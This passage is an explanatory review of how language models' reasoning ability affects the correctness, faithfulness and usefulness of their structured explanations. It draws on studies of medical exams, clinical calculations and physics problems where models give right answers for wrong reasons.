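# How a model's reasoning ability affects the quality of the explanations it writes

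## What a structured explanation is and how its quality is judged

A structured explanation is one that a language model writes in a fixed form, such as numbered steps, a ranked list of diagnoses, a legal memo or a graph of reasons. People ask models for reasons as well as answers, partly because a bare answer gives a reviewer (the person or model deciding whether to accept it) nothing to check. Readers can easily recognise the form, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the contents are right, which depends on what the model knows and how well it reasons.

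The simplest structured explanation is a series of numbered steps. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in which a model works out how many apples John has left after giving two of his five to Jane. The model writes that John starts with five, that giving away two leaves 5 − 2 = 3, and that he therefore has three left.

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, with the evidence for and against each. For a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, a model might rank a blood clot in the lung first because the patient sat still for hours. It might rank a heart attack second because the pain fits but the heart tracing looks normal, and a strained muscle last because pressing on the chest does not hurt.

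A legal memo presents a question, a rule, the facts and a conclusion, in that order. For example, the question might be whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, and the rule might be a statute that gives landlords thirty days to return the money or list the damage. If the landlord has done neither after forty-five days, the conclusion is that the tenant gets the deposit back.

Models write some of this text before the answer, as a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), and some after it, when a user asks why. A model's own account of why it gave an answer is called a self-explanation.

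### Four properties

An explanation is correct if its facts are true and each step follows from what comes before it. It is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the model's answer, and plausible if it looks convincing to a reader. It is useful if it helps a reviewer correctly decide whether to accept the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "actionability" for a similar property, an explanation's ability to help people make informed decisions and act on them.

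Researchers use "faithful" in two senses. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that some use it for text that agrees with the question and the earlier steps, while others use it for text that matches the model's internal process. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the second sense and proposes testing for it by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. The paper adds that a trace can pass such a test and still be wrong.

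An invented case pulls the four apart. A doctor asks a model whether a patient may take amoxicillin, an antibiotic of the penicillin family. The model answers no. That is right, because page 3 of the patient's record notes a severe penicillin allergy. But suppose the note played no part. Engineers delete it and the answer stays the same; they alter an insurance code, 417, and the answer flips. The model might attach any of these explanations to its "no":

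| Explanation | Its one property | Why it lacks the others |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in logical symbols that starts from the allergy note, with every line true and every step in order | Correct | The note did not drive the answer, and the symbols neither persuade nor help a doctor who cannot read them |
| "Field 9 = 417; 417 excludes drug" | Faithful | An insurance code excludes no drug, and the doctor has no idea what 417 stands for |
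| "The patient takes methotrexate, which amoxicillin can raise to toxic levels" | Plausible | The patient takes no methotrexate, the model did not rely on it, and the sentence would read just as well beside a wrong answer |
| "Page 3 lists an allergy to aspirin, and aspirin is a penicillin" | Useful | Any doctor knows that aspirin is not a penicillin, and the note did not drive the answer; but the doctor turns to page 3 and finds the real allergy |

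Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an explanation's technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a doctor would spot flawed reasoning.

They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, yet they recommend treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of the model's internal process. These positions are in tension, and the amoxicillin case favours the recommendation. The doctor can decide about this patient from the record, regardless of what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness matters more to someone who has to predict how the model will treat the next patient. Self-explanations do provide some information for such predictions, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026).

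### Premises and inferences

An explanation can be incorrect because it gets a fact wrong or because it makes a wrong inference. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate the difference with the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The error is factual if the model had a document that gave the year as 1955. It is an error of inference if the model had correctly written that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, and then concluded that he died in 1965.

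Logicians have older names for this: validity and soundness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. It gives roughly this example of a sound argument: all tigers are mammals; no mammal has scales; so no tiger has scales.

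The argument is valid but not sound, because pangolins are mammals and have scales. Replacing "scales" with "feathers" makes both premises true without changing the grammar, the order of the sentences or the "so". Since the two versions have the same form, a reader needs some zoology to tell which one is sound. The false premise went unnoticed in an encyclopedia article on this very subject.

The conclusion about tigers happens to be true, but the reason given for it is wrong. The same premise yields a false conclusion about pangolins. A reviewer who checks only the answer will accept the tiger argument and won't notice that its premise can lead to wrong answers in other cases.

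Faulty inferences are in principle easier to catch from an argument's form alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of concluding that John Paul II is a pope because all popes live at the Vatican and he lives there. Every sentence in that argument was true in his lifetime, but the pattern is invalid because it would make any Vatican resident a pope. In ordinary prose, though, grammar can hide the logical pattern. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" implies that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck" does not imply that Clinton is a duck.

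*Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) applies the distinction to language models with a list of eight kinds of flaw in their explanations. The list separates incorrect information from incorrect reasoning, and missing information from reasoning that stops short of the answer. Even among explanations of correct answers, 13% had a significant flaw.

### Form without content

A model can learn the form of an explanation long before it can reliably get the content right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the basic reason. Spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so large models almost never get them wrong, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern and can't be predicted from other text. Headings, numbering and a measured professional tone also follow consistent patterns. A memo about a deposit and a memo about a patent share their layout and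 their "therefore", so a model can learn the same form from both. But the fact that the landlord in the deposit memo waited forty-five days is specific to that case, and the model's inference from it has to fit that case.

Later training can widen the gap. Developers commonly adjust a model by rewarding responses that human raters prefer, which Agarwal and colleagues argue amounts to rewarding plausibility. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) go further in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, arguing that models reproduce the reasoning structures of human writing without performing the inferences. That view is contested, but even a model that reasons well on many problems may produce the appearance of reasoning more easily than actual reasoning.

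Experiments show that a model can answer correctly while writing an invalid trace, the series of steps that leads to its answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on synthetic school mathematics, where a program can check every line of a trace, including whether each step uses the right quantities. In one version, they paired each training problem with the worked solution to a different problem. The resulting models never wrote a valid trace, since the quantities in their traces belonged to other problems. On problems of the lengths used in training, these models still answered 82% correctly, mostly by getting the short ones right.

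Models trained only on valid solutions did far better, until the problems were longer than any in training. On the hardest set, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. In the paper's example, a step should add the number of salivary glands per manatee, but it adds the number of manatees per salt marsh. Both numbers are 21, so the sum is still correct.

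Evidence from medicine is closer to real use. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with eight billion parameters, to imitate a stronger model's worked answers to medical exam questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,273 test questions, by majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. Another model, told to ignore tone and fluency, then judged each step of the explanations. The share of steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the stronger model. In one example, Qwen3-8B picked the right option both before and after training, but afterwards it treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as an impaired ability to concentrate it. Hedging words appeared about as often as before, so readers could not tell from the tone that the explanations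 had become less reliable.

The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two clinical experts, who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, found a rise of about 13 points rather than 20. The effect was smaller in larger models of the same family, and absent on a set of general science questions that needed only short explanations. Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, improved in both its answers and its steps. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the danger arises when a model is capable enough to learn to sound like an expert and a short answer provides little check on the many claims around it.

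### The arithmetic of long explanations

Length compounds the problem, because an explanation is correct only if every step in it is. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the whole is right with probability *p*ⁿ. For eight steps:

- 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92
- 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66
- 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27

So a model that gets 85% of its steps right writes a fully correct eight-step explanation only about one time in four. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of having made no errors falls to *s*. The number is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy on each step. For a 50% chance, that gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, between 13 and 14 at 95%, and a little over 4 at 85%, so a small gain in accuracy adds far more steps when accuracy is already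 high.

Treating errors in different steps as independent is only an approximation, because one error makes another more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% for steps that follow a correct step and 8.9% for steps that follow a mistaken one. Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's earlier output and saw its later accuracy fall, though the effect was largely absent in recent models that write out a reasoning trace before answering.

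With the rates from *The Deterministic Horizon*, this kind of clustering raises the chance that eight steps all succeed to about 78%, only about one percentage point higher than if the same number of errors fell at random. Its main effect is to make an explanation with one error more likely to contain a second.

Uneven difficulty matters more. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on easy cases and 91% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average step accuracy is 95%, but about 70% of its eight-step explanations are flawless, compared with 66% if every step had a 95% chance of being right. Most of the flawed explanations are for hard cases.

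A later step may also correct an earlier one, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) allows when reasoning backtracks. The 27% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the final answer is right. The final answer is fairly often right despite a bad step, which is how models produce right answers with wrong reasons.

### Why weak reasoners stay in use

A weak reasoner is a model whose knowledge or inference is not reliable enough for its task. Hospitals often do not use the strongest models, because health privacy law in the United States and data protection law in Europe restrict what they may send to an outside company. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) describes a shift towards models that run behind the hospital's firewall. In an earlier study it cites, one such model, a specially tuned Mistral 7B, matched cancer specialists' recommendations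 in at most 79% of cases.

The law does not strictly require this choice. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (2026) concedes that cloud services can comply with the American rules if the vendor signs the right agreement. Its main objection is that using a cloud service creates dependence on the vendor.

Cost and hardware limits also favour small models. *HARISSA* (2026) puts the price of a frontier model at $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Running a model on a laptop or phone avoids that cost, but these devices can handle only a few billion parameters. Models that small fail mostly on questions that need specialised knowledge or several steps of reasoning, which are also the questions where a reviewer would most want a sound explanation. Letting a small model reason for longer often helps, but a clinician between patients cannot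 wait more than a minute. Larger open-weight models would do better and keep the data on site, but dental schools and small practice networks may lack the machines to run them, as *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) notes.

Any model, large or small, becomes a weak reasoner on a hard enough task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total, a design that ruled out missing knowledge and poor planning as causes of failure. In September 2025, GPT-5 did best, completing more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432, and DeepSeek-V3, answering without a reasoning trace, could not complete four.

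## Correct answers with wrong reasons on the Spanish medical residency exam

Every year, doctors who want specialist training in Spain sit a national multiple-choice exam, the *Médico Interno Residente* or MIR. Their rank determines how early they choose a specialty and a hospital. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on the exam. Each runs on a single workstation graphics card, which a hospital can realistically own. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. MedGemma is Gemma with further medical training.

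The models did well by the exam's own standards. On 1,552 questions from the 2018 to 2025 exams, the three larger models chose the right option about 75% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so 62% of the time. MedGemma-27B's score on the 2023 exam would have placed a candidate roughly 3,000th in the country, which was still high enough for a cardiology residency.

The score depends only on which options a model picks. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used physicians' commentary on MIR questions, published by CasiMedicos, to examine the reasons as well. The physicians discussed at least two of the options for 123 questions. The researchers dropped 15 of these because the physician's answer differed from the official one, leaving 108.

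For each of the four options, a model had to say whether to mark it and give a one-sentence clinical reason. It then gave its final answer. A separate judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared each reason with the physician's comment on the same option and labelled it as the same reason, a different but valid reason, or a wrong one. "Wrong" included reasons that were false, unsupported, irrelevant or too vague.

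Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues counted a correct answer as "right answer, wrong reason" if the model had rejected at least one wrong option for a reason that the judge labelled wrong. (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, use the phrase for a failure of faithfulness instead.)

One question from the 2015 exam describes a former smoker with chronic lung disease who has newly developed clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips that makes the nails curve. The most plausible cause is lung cancer. MedGemma-27B chose this answer, but its reason for ruling out pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) was that fibrosis does not usually occur with clubbing. This is wrong, because fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. The physician who wrote the commentary ruled out fibrosis because the other conditions can also cause clubbing, but not so suddenly.

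The false statement didn't make MedGemma's answer wrong, since fibrosis was incorrect anyway. But a student who learned it might rule out fibrosis in a patient whose fingertips had changed over several years, when it could well be the right diagnosis. The false premise about mammals and scales carries the same risk. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that wrong answers to medical exam questions also typically contain a single false fact in a fluent explanation.

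### The rates for the four models

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues report the rates below with 95% intervals. Multiplying each rate by the number of correct answers gives how many of them have a wrong reason. The other correct answers have sound reasons.

| Model | Correct answers, of 108 | Of these, with a wrong reason | Rate (95% interval) | Correct with sound reasons, of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
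| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 23 | 38% (27–51%) | 37 (34%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 15 | 19% (12–29%) | 64 (59%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 11 | 15% (9–25%) | 61 (56%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 9 | 13% (7–24%) | 58 (54%) |

The rate of wrong reasons covers only correct answers because a model that picks a wrong option must also reject the right one, and there is no sound reason for doing that. Qwen3-8B answered 48 of the 108 questions incorrectly, so counting wrong reasons across all the questions would largely repeat its accuracy score. When a model answers correctly, all its reasons can be sound, and the rate measures how often they are not. Models with similar accuracy can have different rates. Gemma-3-27B gave a wrong reason in 9 of its 67 correct answers, while Qwen3-8B did so in 23 of its 60.

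The separation isn't perfect, because the judge graded each model only on the questions that model got right, so the sets differed. Qwen3-8B's 60 questions are probably easier on average, which should make its reasons look better than they would on the larger models' sets.

Guessing has the opposite effect. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks one of the four options at random on the rest. To score 56%, it would need to answer 41% of the questions without guessing, and about a quarter of its correct answers would be guesses. At Qwen3-14B's score of 73%, only about one in eight would be. Some of the gap between the two Qwen models may therefore come from lucky guesses with invented reasons, which a reviewer would still want to know about.

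The rates fall steadily down the table, but only two of the six pairwise differences between the four models were statistically significant. Making six comparisons increases the chance of a false positive, so the researchers used Holm's method to raise the *p*-values. After this adjustment, Qwen3-8B differed significantly from Gemma-3-27B (*p* = 0.011) and MedGemma-27B (*p* = 0.024), but the *p*-value for its difference from Qwen3-14B was just above the usual threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.053). The three larger models did not differ significantly from one another.

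The two Qwen models are the only pair in which size varies within one family, because the Gemma models come from a different developer and had different training. There is fairly good evidence that the smallest model gives worse reasons than the 27-billion-parameter models, but weaker evidence that size is the cause. Nothing here suggests that going from 14 to 27 billion parameters helps.

The last column gives the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with sound reasons, which may be more useful to a hospital or a medical school than the rate of wrong reasons. Qwen3-8B answered 60 of the 108 questions correctly but gave wrong reasons for 23 of them, so its share is 37 / 108, or 34%. Qwen3-14B answered 19 more questions correctly than Qwen3-8B, and 27 more correctly with sound reasons. Gemma-3-27B has the lowest rate of wrong reasons but comes third on this measure because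 it answered fewer questions correctly.

Answers counted as sound may still contain wrong reasons. The commentary does not cover every option, so some of the model's reasons for rejecting options went ungraded, and the measure leaves out the reason it gave for the right option.

### Medical training, confidence and the effect of asking for reasons

Medical training made no measurable difference to how often the models gave wrong reasons for correct answers. MedGemma-27B gave a wrong reason on 11 of 72 correct answers and Gemma-3-27B on 9 of 67, a difference easily explained by chance (unadjusted *p* = 0.81). Because MedGemma starts from Gemma, comparing them is close to a controlled test of the training, but the sample is small and the true rates could differ by ten percentage points in either direction. Jiang and colleagues found that a different kind of medical training made Qwen3-8B's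 explanations much less accurate, and the sample here is too small to rule out a milder effect of that sort.

On the 1,552 questions, MedGemma was 2.3 points less accurate than Gemma. It was also less overconfident, but only because its confidence was lower for right and wrong answers alike. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than Gemma's did.

The models' confidence did not help identify the bad reasons either. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option when it had to name only the option's number. Across the whole exam, given one right and one wrong answer from one of the larger models, the right one had the higher confidence about 80% of the time. But correct answers had almost the same confidence whether their reasons were wrong or sound. The differences ranged from −0.4 to +2.0 percentage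 points, and only Qwen3-14B's was clearly different from zero. That model was slightly more confident when its reasons were wrong.

This confidence came from a separate run in which the models wrote no reasons, so it might not reflect flaws in their reasons. But the confidence they stated alongside their reasons did not separate the two groups either. A hospital could catch some wrong answers by sending low-confidence ones to a specialist, but this would not be especially likely to catch right answers with wrong reasons.

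Asking for reasons also lowered accuracy. On the same 108 questions, it fell from 60% to 56% for Qwen3-8B, from 77% to 73% for Qwen3-14B, from 71% to 67% for MedGemma-27B, and from 77% to 62% for Gemma-3-27B. The format may be one cause, because a model has to give a verdict on the first option before writing anything about the others.

Gemma's score dropped 15 points when it had to explain its answers, a loss of about 16 correct answers. If its reasons would have been weakest on those questions, losing them lowered its rate of wrong reasons, which makes its good result on reasons harder to interpret. The drop also shows that an exam score from a run without explanations is a poor guide to how the same model will do when a clinician asks it to explain itself.

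### How reliable the judge was

No physician has checked the judge's labels, and the paper's examples include a mistake. One question asks which statement is true of a diabetic patient with advanced kidney failure. A false option is that the patient is unlikely to be losing more than 500 mg of protein a day in the urine. Gemma-3-27B rejected it because such a loss is likely, which is also the physician's reason, but the judge labelled the reason wrong. It made this mistake for three of the four models. The judge seems prone to mislabelling reasons that negate a negatively worded option, which inflates the rates for all the models.

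Judge errors would not explain the gap between the models if they affected all of them equally. If four of each model's flagged answers were judge errors, the rates would be 32%, 14%, 10% and 7%, in the order of the table. For Qwen3-8B's rate to fall to Qwen3-14B's 19%, about half of its 23 flagged answers would have to be judge errors, and all 15 of Qwen3-14B's would have to be correctly flagged. That could happen if the smaller model's wording led to more judge errors, but a physician would have to check the answers to find out.

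The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, may also have been too lenient. It labelled 64–74% of the reasons for rejecting wrong options as valid but different from the physician's. In those cases the physician's commentary is less useful for checking the reason, so the judge has to rely more on its own medical knowledge. If it has the same misconception as the model it is grading, it will accept a false reason, and the true rate of wrong reasons will be higher than the reported one.

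The set-up limits how far the results generalize. The Qwen3 models can write a long reasoning trace before they answer, but the researchers switched off this thinking mode so that all four models would answer directly. A hospital could leave it on, and the extra reasoning might catch some of the errors. The researchers also used a single prompt, in Spanish, and ran the Gemma models at lower numerical precision than the Qwen models.

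All 108 questions were public before the models were released, so the models might have memorised some of the answers. The wider exam results give little sign of this, because candidates sat the 2025 exam after the release and all four models did at least as well on it as on the earlier exams.

### Physicians' grading of GPT-4V in 2024

Earlier work did use physicians as graders. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step, in separate sections. Nine physicians graded these sections for questions in their own specialties, using the journal's official explanations as a reference.

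GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, about as often as physicians working without reference materials (77.8%). In 35.5% of its correct answers, at least one section of the explanation was flawed. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4%, and the recalled knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis for a patient with abnormal pupils but gave no sound reason for excluding a similar condition with a very different cause, the kind of failure counted in the MIR study.

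A model can misread an image and still answer correctly if the question's text contains enough information. This may have happened often in the MIR study. On 171 questions that came with a clinical image, Gemma-3-27B scored 67.8% with the right image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from another question.

Physicians also sometimes disagree when grading. Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When Jin and colleagues had further physicians grade 34 of the questions, agreement was moderate to substantial, with Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.70 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Graders who had answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the specialties. The number of flaws found therefore depends partly on how much the grader knows, which is another reason to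 have a physician check Llama's labels.

### Frontier models

More capable models also give wrong reasons for right answers. The reported rate depends a good deal on what a study counts as a wrong reason.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical thinking with multiple images*, come closest to repeating the comparison between weaker and stronger models. They gave models questions that required a diagnosis from several scans, then split each explanation into steps and checked whether each step was true. In explanations of correct answers, 84.8% of GPT-5's steps were true, compared with 75.8% of MedGemma-27B's. For the steps critical to the diagnosis, the rates were nearly equal, at 95.9% and 95.1%.

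The weaker model's extra errors were therefore mostly in side remarks. But this pattern is likely in any sample limited to correct answers, because a false critical step usually leads to a wrong answer, which the sample excludes. When the final answer was wrong, only 75% of GPT-5's critical steps and 68% of MedGemma's were true.

GPT-5's explanations had about nine steps on average. If errors were independent, 84.8% accuracy per step would leave fewer than a quarter of nine-step explanations error-free. GPT-5 graded its own steps, but its labels agreed well with those of two medical experts on a sample of 202 steps.

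*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Singh and Chandrasekhar, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for the same model, GPT-5, on an American exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. In 42 of 44 sampled correct answers, the reasoning fully matched the official explanation. With a sample this small, the true rate of imperfect reasoning could be as high as 15%, so the result does not clearly separate GPT-5 from Gemma-3-27B on the MIR. The reasoning was also easier to get right, because GPT-5 had to justify only the option it chose, and only briefly, whereas the models on the MIR had to explain why they rejected each of the others. Even so, seven of the 44 answers cited a reference that did not exist or did not support the claim. A single reviewer did all the grading.

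In physics, newer models made errors about as often as the larger models did on the MIR, but hardly any of the errors affected the answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected step-by-step solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 very hard questions. Of 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. Another seven had a false side claim, and seven more had a slip in algebra or arithmetic that did not affect the result.

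Only two of the 154 responses lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about the amplitude rather than the frequency.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives far higher figures for frontier science questions. It estimates that the three strongest models tested took shortcuts in about 37% of solutions in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry, after a correction based on blind labels from experts with PhDs. The two studies probably differ in part because Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error, so a solution that took a shortcut to the right formula could still pass their test.

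Other studies show how much models differ in their reasoning errors, but they can't give a rate of right answers with wrong reasons because they don't grade the reasoning behind right and wrong answers separately. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 graded reasoning traces on blood cancer cases. The rate was 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models, and 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

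Models that recommend treatment about equally well can still differ in the quality of their reasoning. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended appropriate treatment in 100% of cases and Gemini Pro 3 in 98%. Assessors rated the reasoning as good in 61% of Claude's responses and 40% of Gemini's.

Good format and style do not indicate sound clinical reasoning. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) found that three frontier models met 87.5–100% of the criteria for format and style, but 28.5–44.8% of those for clinical reasoning and safety. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its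 reasoning traces.

There is also evidence that better answers tend to come with better reasons. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) tested ten commercial models on patient records from a public hospital in South Africa and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning. This suggests that right diagnoses seldom came with bad reasons, but the three models that did the scoring saw neither the patients' records nor the expert panel's reasoning. They could check whether an explanation led to the panel's diagnosis, but not whether it described the patient correctly.

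## Missing facts and faulty inferences in smaller models' explanations

On the Spanish residency exam, the smallest of the four models most often gave wrong reasons for correct answers. The study grouped false facts and faulty inferences under one label, but they need different remedies. Letting a small model search a textbook helps if it lacks facts, but does little if it misapplies what it reads.

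### Medical questions with and without answer options

*From Small to Large* compares a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 medical questions. When given answer options, the larger models scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. The gap ranged from zero for DeepSeek's pair to 18.7 points for Meta's, whose two models also differ in age and training.

The larger models' lead varied widely with the kind of question. PubMedQA, one of the four question sets, supplies the abstract of a medical study and asks for a yes, no or maybe, so a model is given most of the facts it needs. The larger models led by only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, compared with 10.8 on MedMCQA, where a typical question asks for a single fact. This would fit the smaller models mainly lacking knowledge. But even the best model scored only 82% on PubMedQA, barely above GPT-4 in 2023, so debatable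 official answers may be keeping all the scores close together. The widest gap, 13.4 points, was on clinical cases that require both knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

The researchers then took the options away from the other three sets and had a separate model grade the free-text answers. Mean accuracy over twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The smaller models dropped from about 77% to 44% and the larger ones from about 87% to 58%, so the gap widened from 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points. Measured in odds, however, the gap narrowed. The larger models' odds of being right were about twice the smaller models' with the options, and about 1.7 times without them.

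A model with a vague idea of which drugs treat a disease can often pick the right one from a list of four, but can't name it without the list. The drop therefore suggests that multiple-choice scores hide gaps in knowledge, though the test probably exaggerates those gaps. Some questions make little sense without their options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a child's lower molar. The models also wrote much less without options. MedGemma-27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with them and about 180 without. That count includes the question itself, which left hardly any room for reasoning.

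In one example from the paper, a smaller and a larger Qwen model answer the same MedMCQA question from the same prompt. Their explanations have the same length, layout and confident tone, but differ on one anatomical fact, which determines the answer. The smaller model's argument is coherent but starts from a false premise. As in the example about tigers and scales, only a reader who knows the subject can spot the error.

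The study's grader scored only the answers, so the paper's claim that wrong answers typically take this form is an impression rather than a measurement. Finding out which part of an explanation fails requires grading each part separately.

### Medical calculations, graded stage by stage

Doctors often use standard formulas, for example to estimate kidney function or the risk of a stroke. MedCalc-Bench tests models on about a thousand such calculations. In each task, the model reads a patient's notes and calculates a number, and the original scoring accepts any answer within 5% of the right one.

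Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed 108 faulty tasks and graded the remaining 940 in four stages. An explanation passed only if the model chose the right formula, took the right values from the notes, did the arithmetic correctly and reached the right final number. Another language model did the grading. It compared the formula and values with reference answers but judged the arithmetic without a reference, so that correct arithmetic based on a wrong formula would still count as correct.

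One of their cases shows what the original scoring missed. A man with very high blood sugar has a measured sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527. High glucose lowers the sodium reading, and the task asks for a correction by a particular formula:

127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

The model instead calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. It read both values correctly and made no arithmetic error, but its formula had the wrong coefficient and left out the subtraction. The original scoring accepted any answer from 130.4 to 144.1, so it marked this one correct.

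Under the new grading, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of the fall may come from the stricter tolerance for the final number rather than from bad reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models two aids: a search tool that put the right formula into the prompt, and the ability to write a short program to do the arithmetic. The table shows the share of tasks in which every stage was correct. In equation tasks, the model fills in a formula, and in scoring tasks, it adds up points for findings such as recent surgery.

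| Model | Equations, unaided | Equations, both aids | Scoring, unaided | Scoring, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 2% | 68% | 5% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 70% | 7% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 69% | 10% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 75% | 17% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43% | 78% | 27% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 73% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 64% | 43% | 51% |

Every small model in the table that was scored with both aids beat an unaided GPT-4o on equations. The aids also cut the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's lead over the 4-billion one on equations from about 18 points to about 10. Much of the larger model's advantage therefore came from knowing formulas and doing arithmetic reliably, and a hospital can supply both from outside the model. However, a model needs a minimum level of skill to use the aids. Llama-3.2-3B has no score with them because it couldn't write a program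 that ran.

The aids helped less with scoring tasks, where a model that knows the scoring rule still has to interpret the clinical note to decide whether the patient fits it. For instance, if the note describes a swollen abdomen, the model may need to add points for mild fluid build-up to a liver score, even though the note never uses that term.

The most direct evidence that knowledge and calculation fail separately comes from giving Llama-3.1-8B one aid at a time. A second grader counted the errors of each type, and an answer could contain several:

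| Type of error | Unaided | Formula only | Program only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Wrong value from the notes | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Misread clinical meaning | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

Supplying the formula removed 72% of the formula errors and 25% of the arithmetic errors. The program removed 79% of the arithmetic errors and none of the formula errors. If one general weakness had caused both kinds of error, each aid should have reduced both by similar amounts.

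Asking the model to check its own work had a similarly uneven effect and did not improve overall accuracy. Arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 101, but formula errors rose from 757 to 818. A model can catch a bad sum by redoing it, but rereading its answer won't give it a formula it never learned. The revised answers also left out a required value more than twice as often, so some of the arithmetic errors may have disappeared because the model never reached the arithmetic.

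These counts are approximate. On a sample of 46 tasks, the grader agreed with medical experts on 78–98% of the stage grades, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement on error types was lower, at 73–90%. Still, grader inaccuracy alone would not easily produce this pattern, because the grader's mistakes would have to change with the aid.

### Errors in reading intensive-care records

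Formula and arithmetic are unusually easy to tell apart. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which facts and inferences are harder to separate. They asked models to sort intensive-care patients by the breathing support they had received, a kind of sorting called phenotyping. The support could be a ventilator connected to a tube in the windpipe, a ventilator with a mask, or high-flow oxygen through the nose, and some patients moved from one to another.

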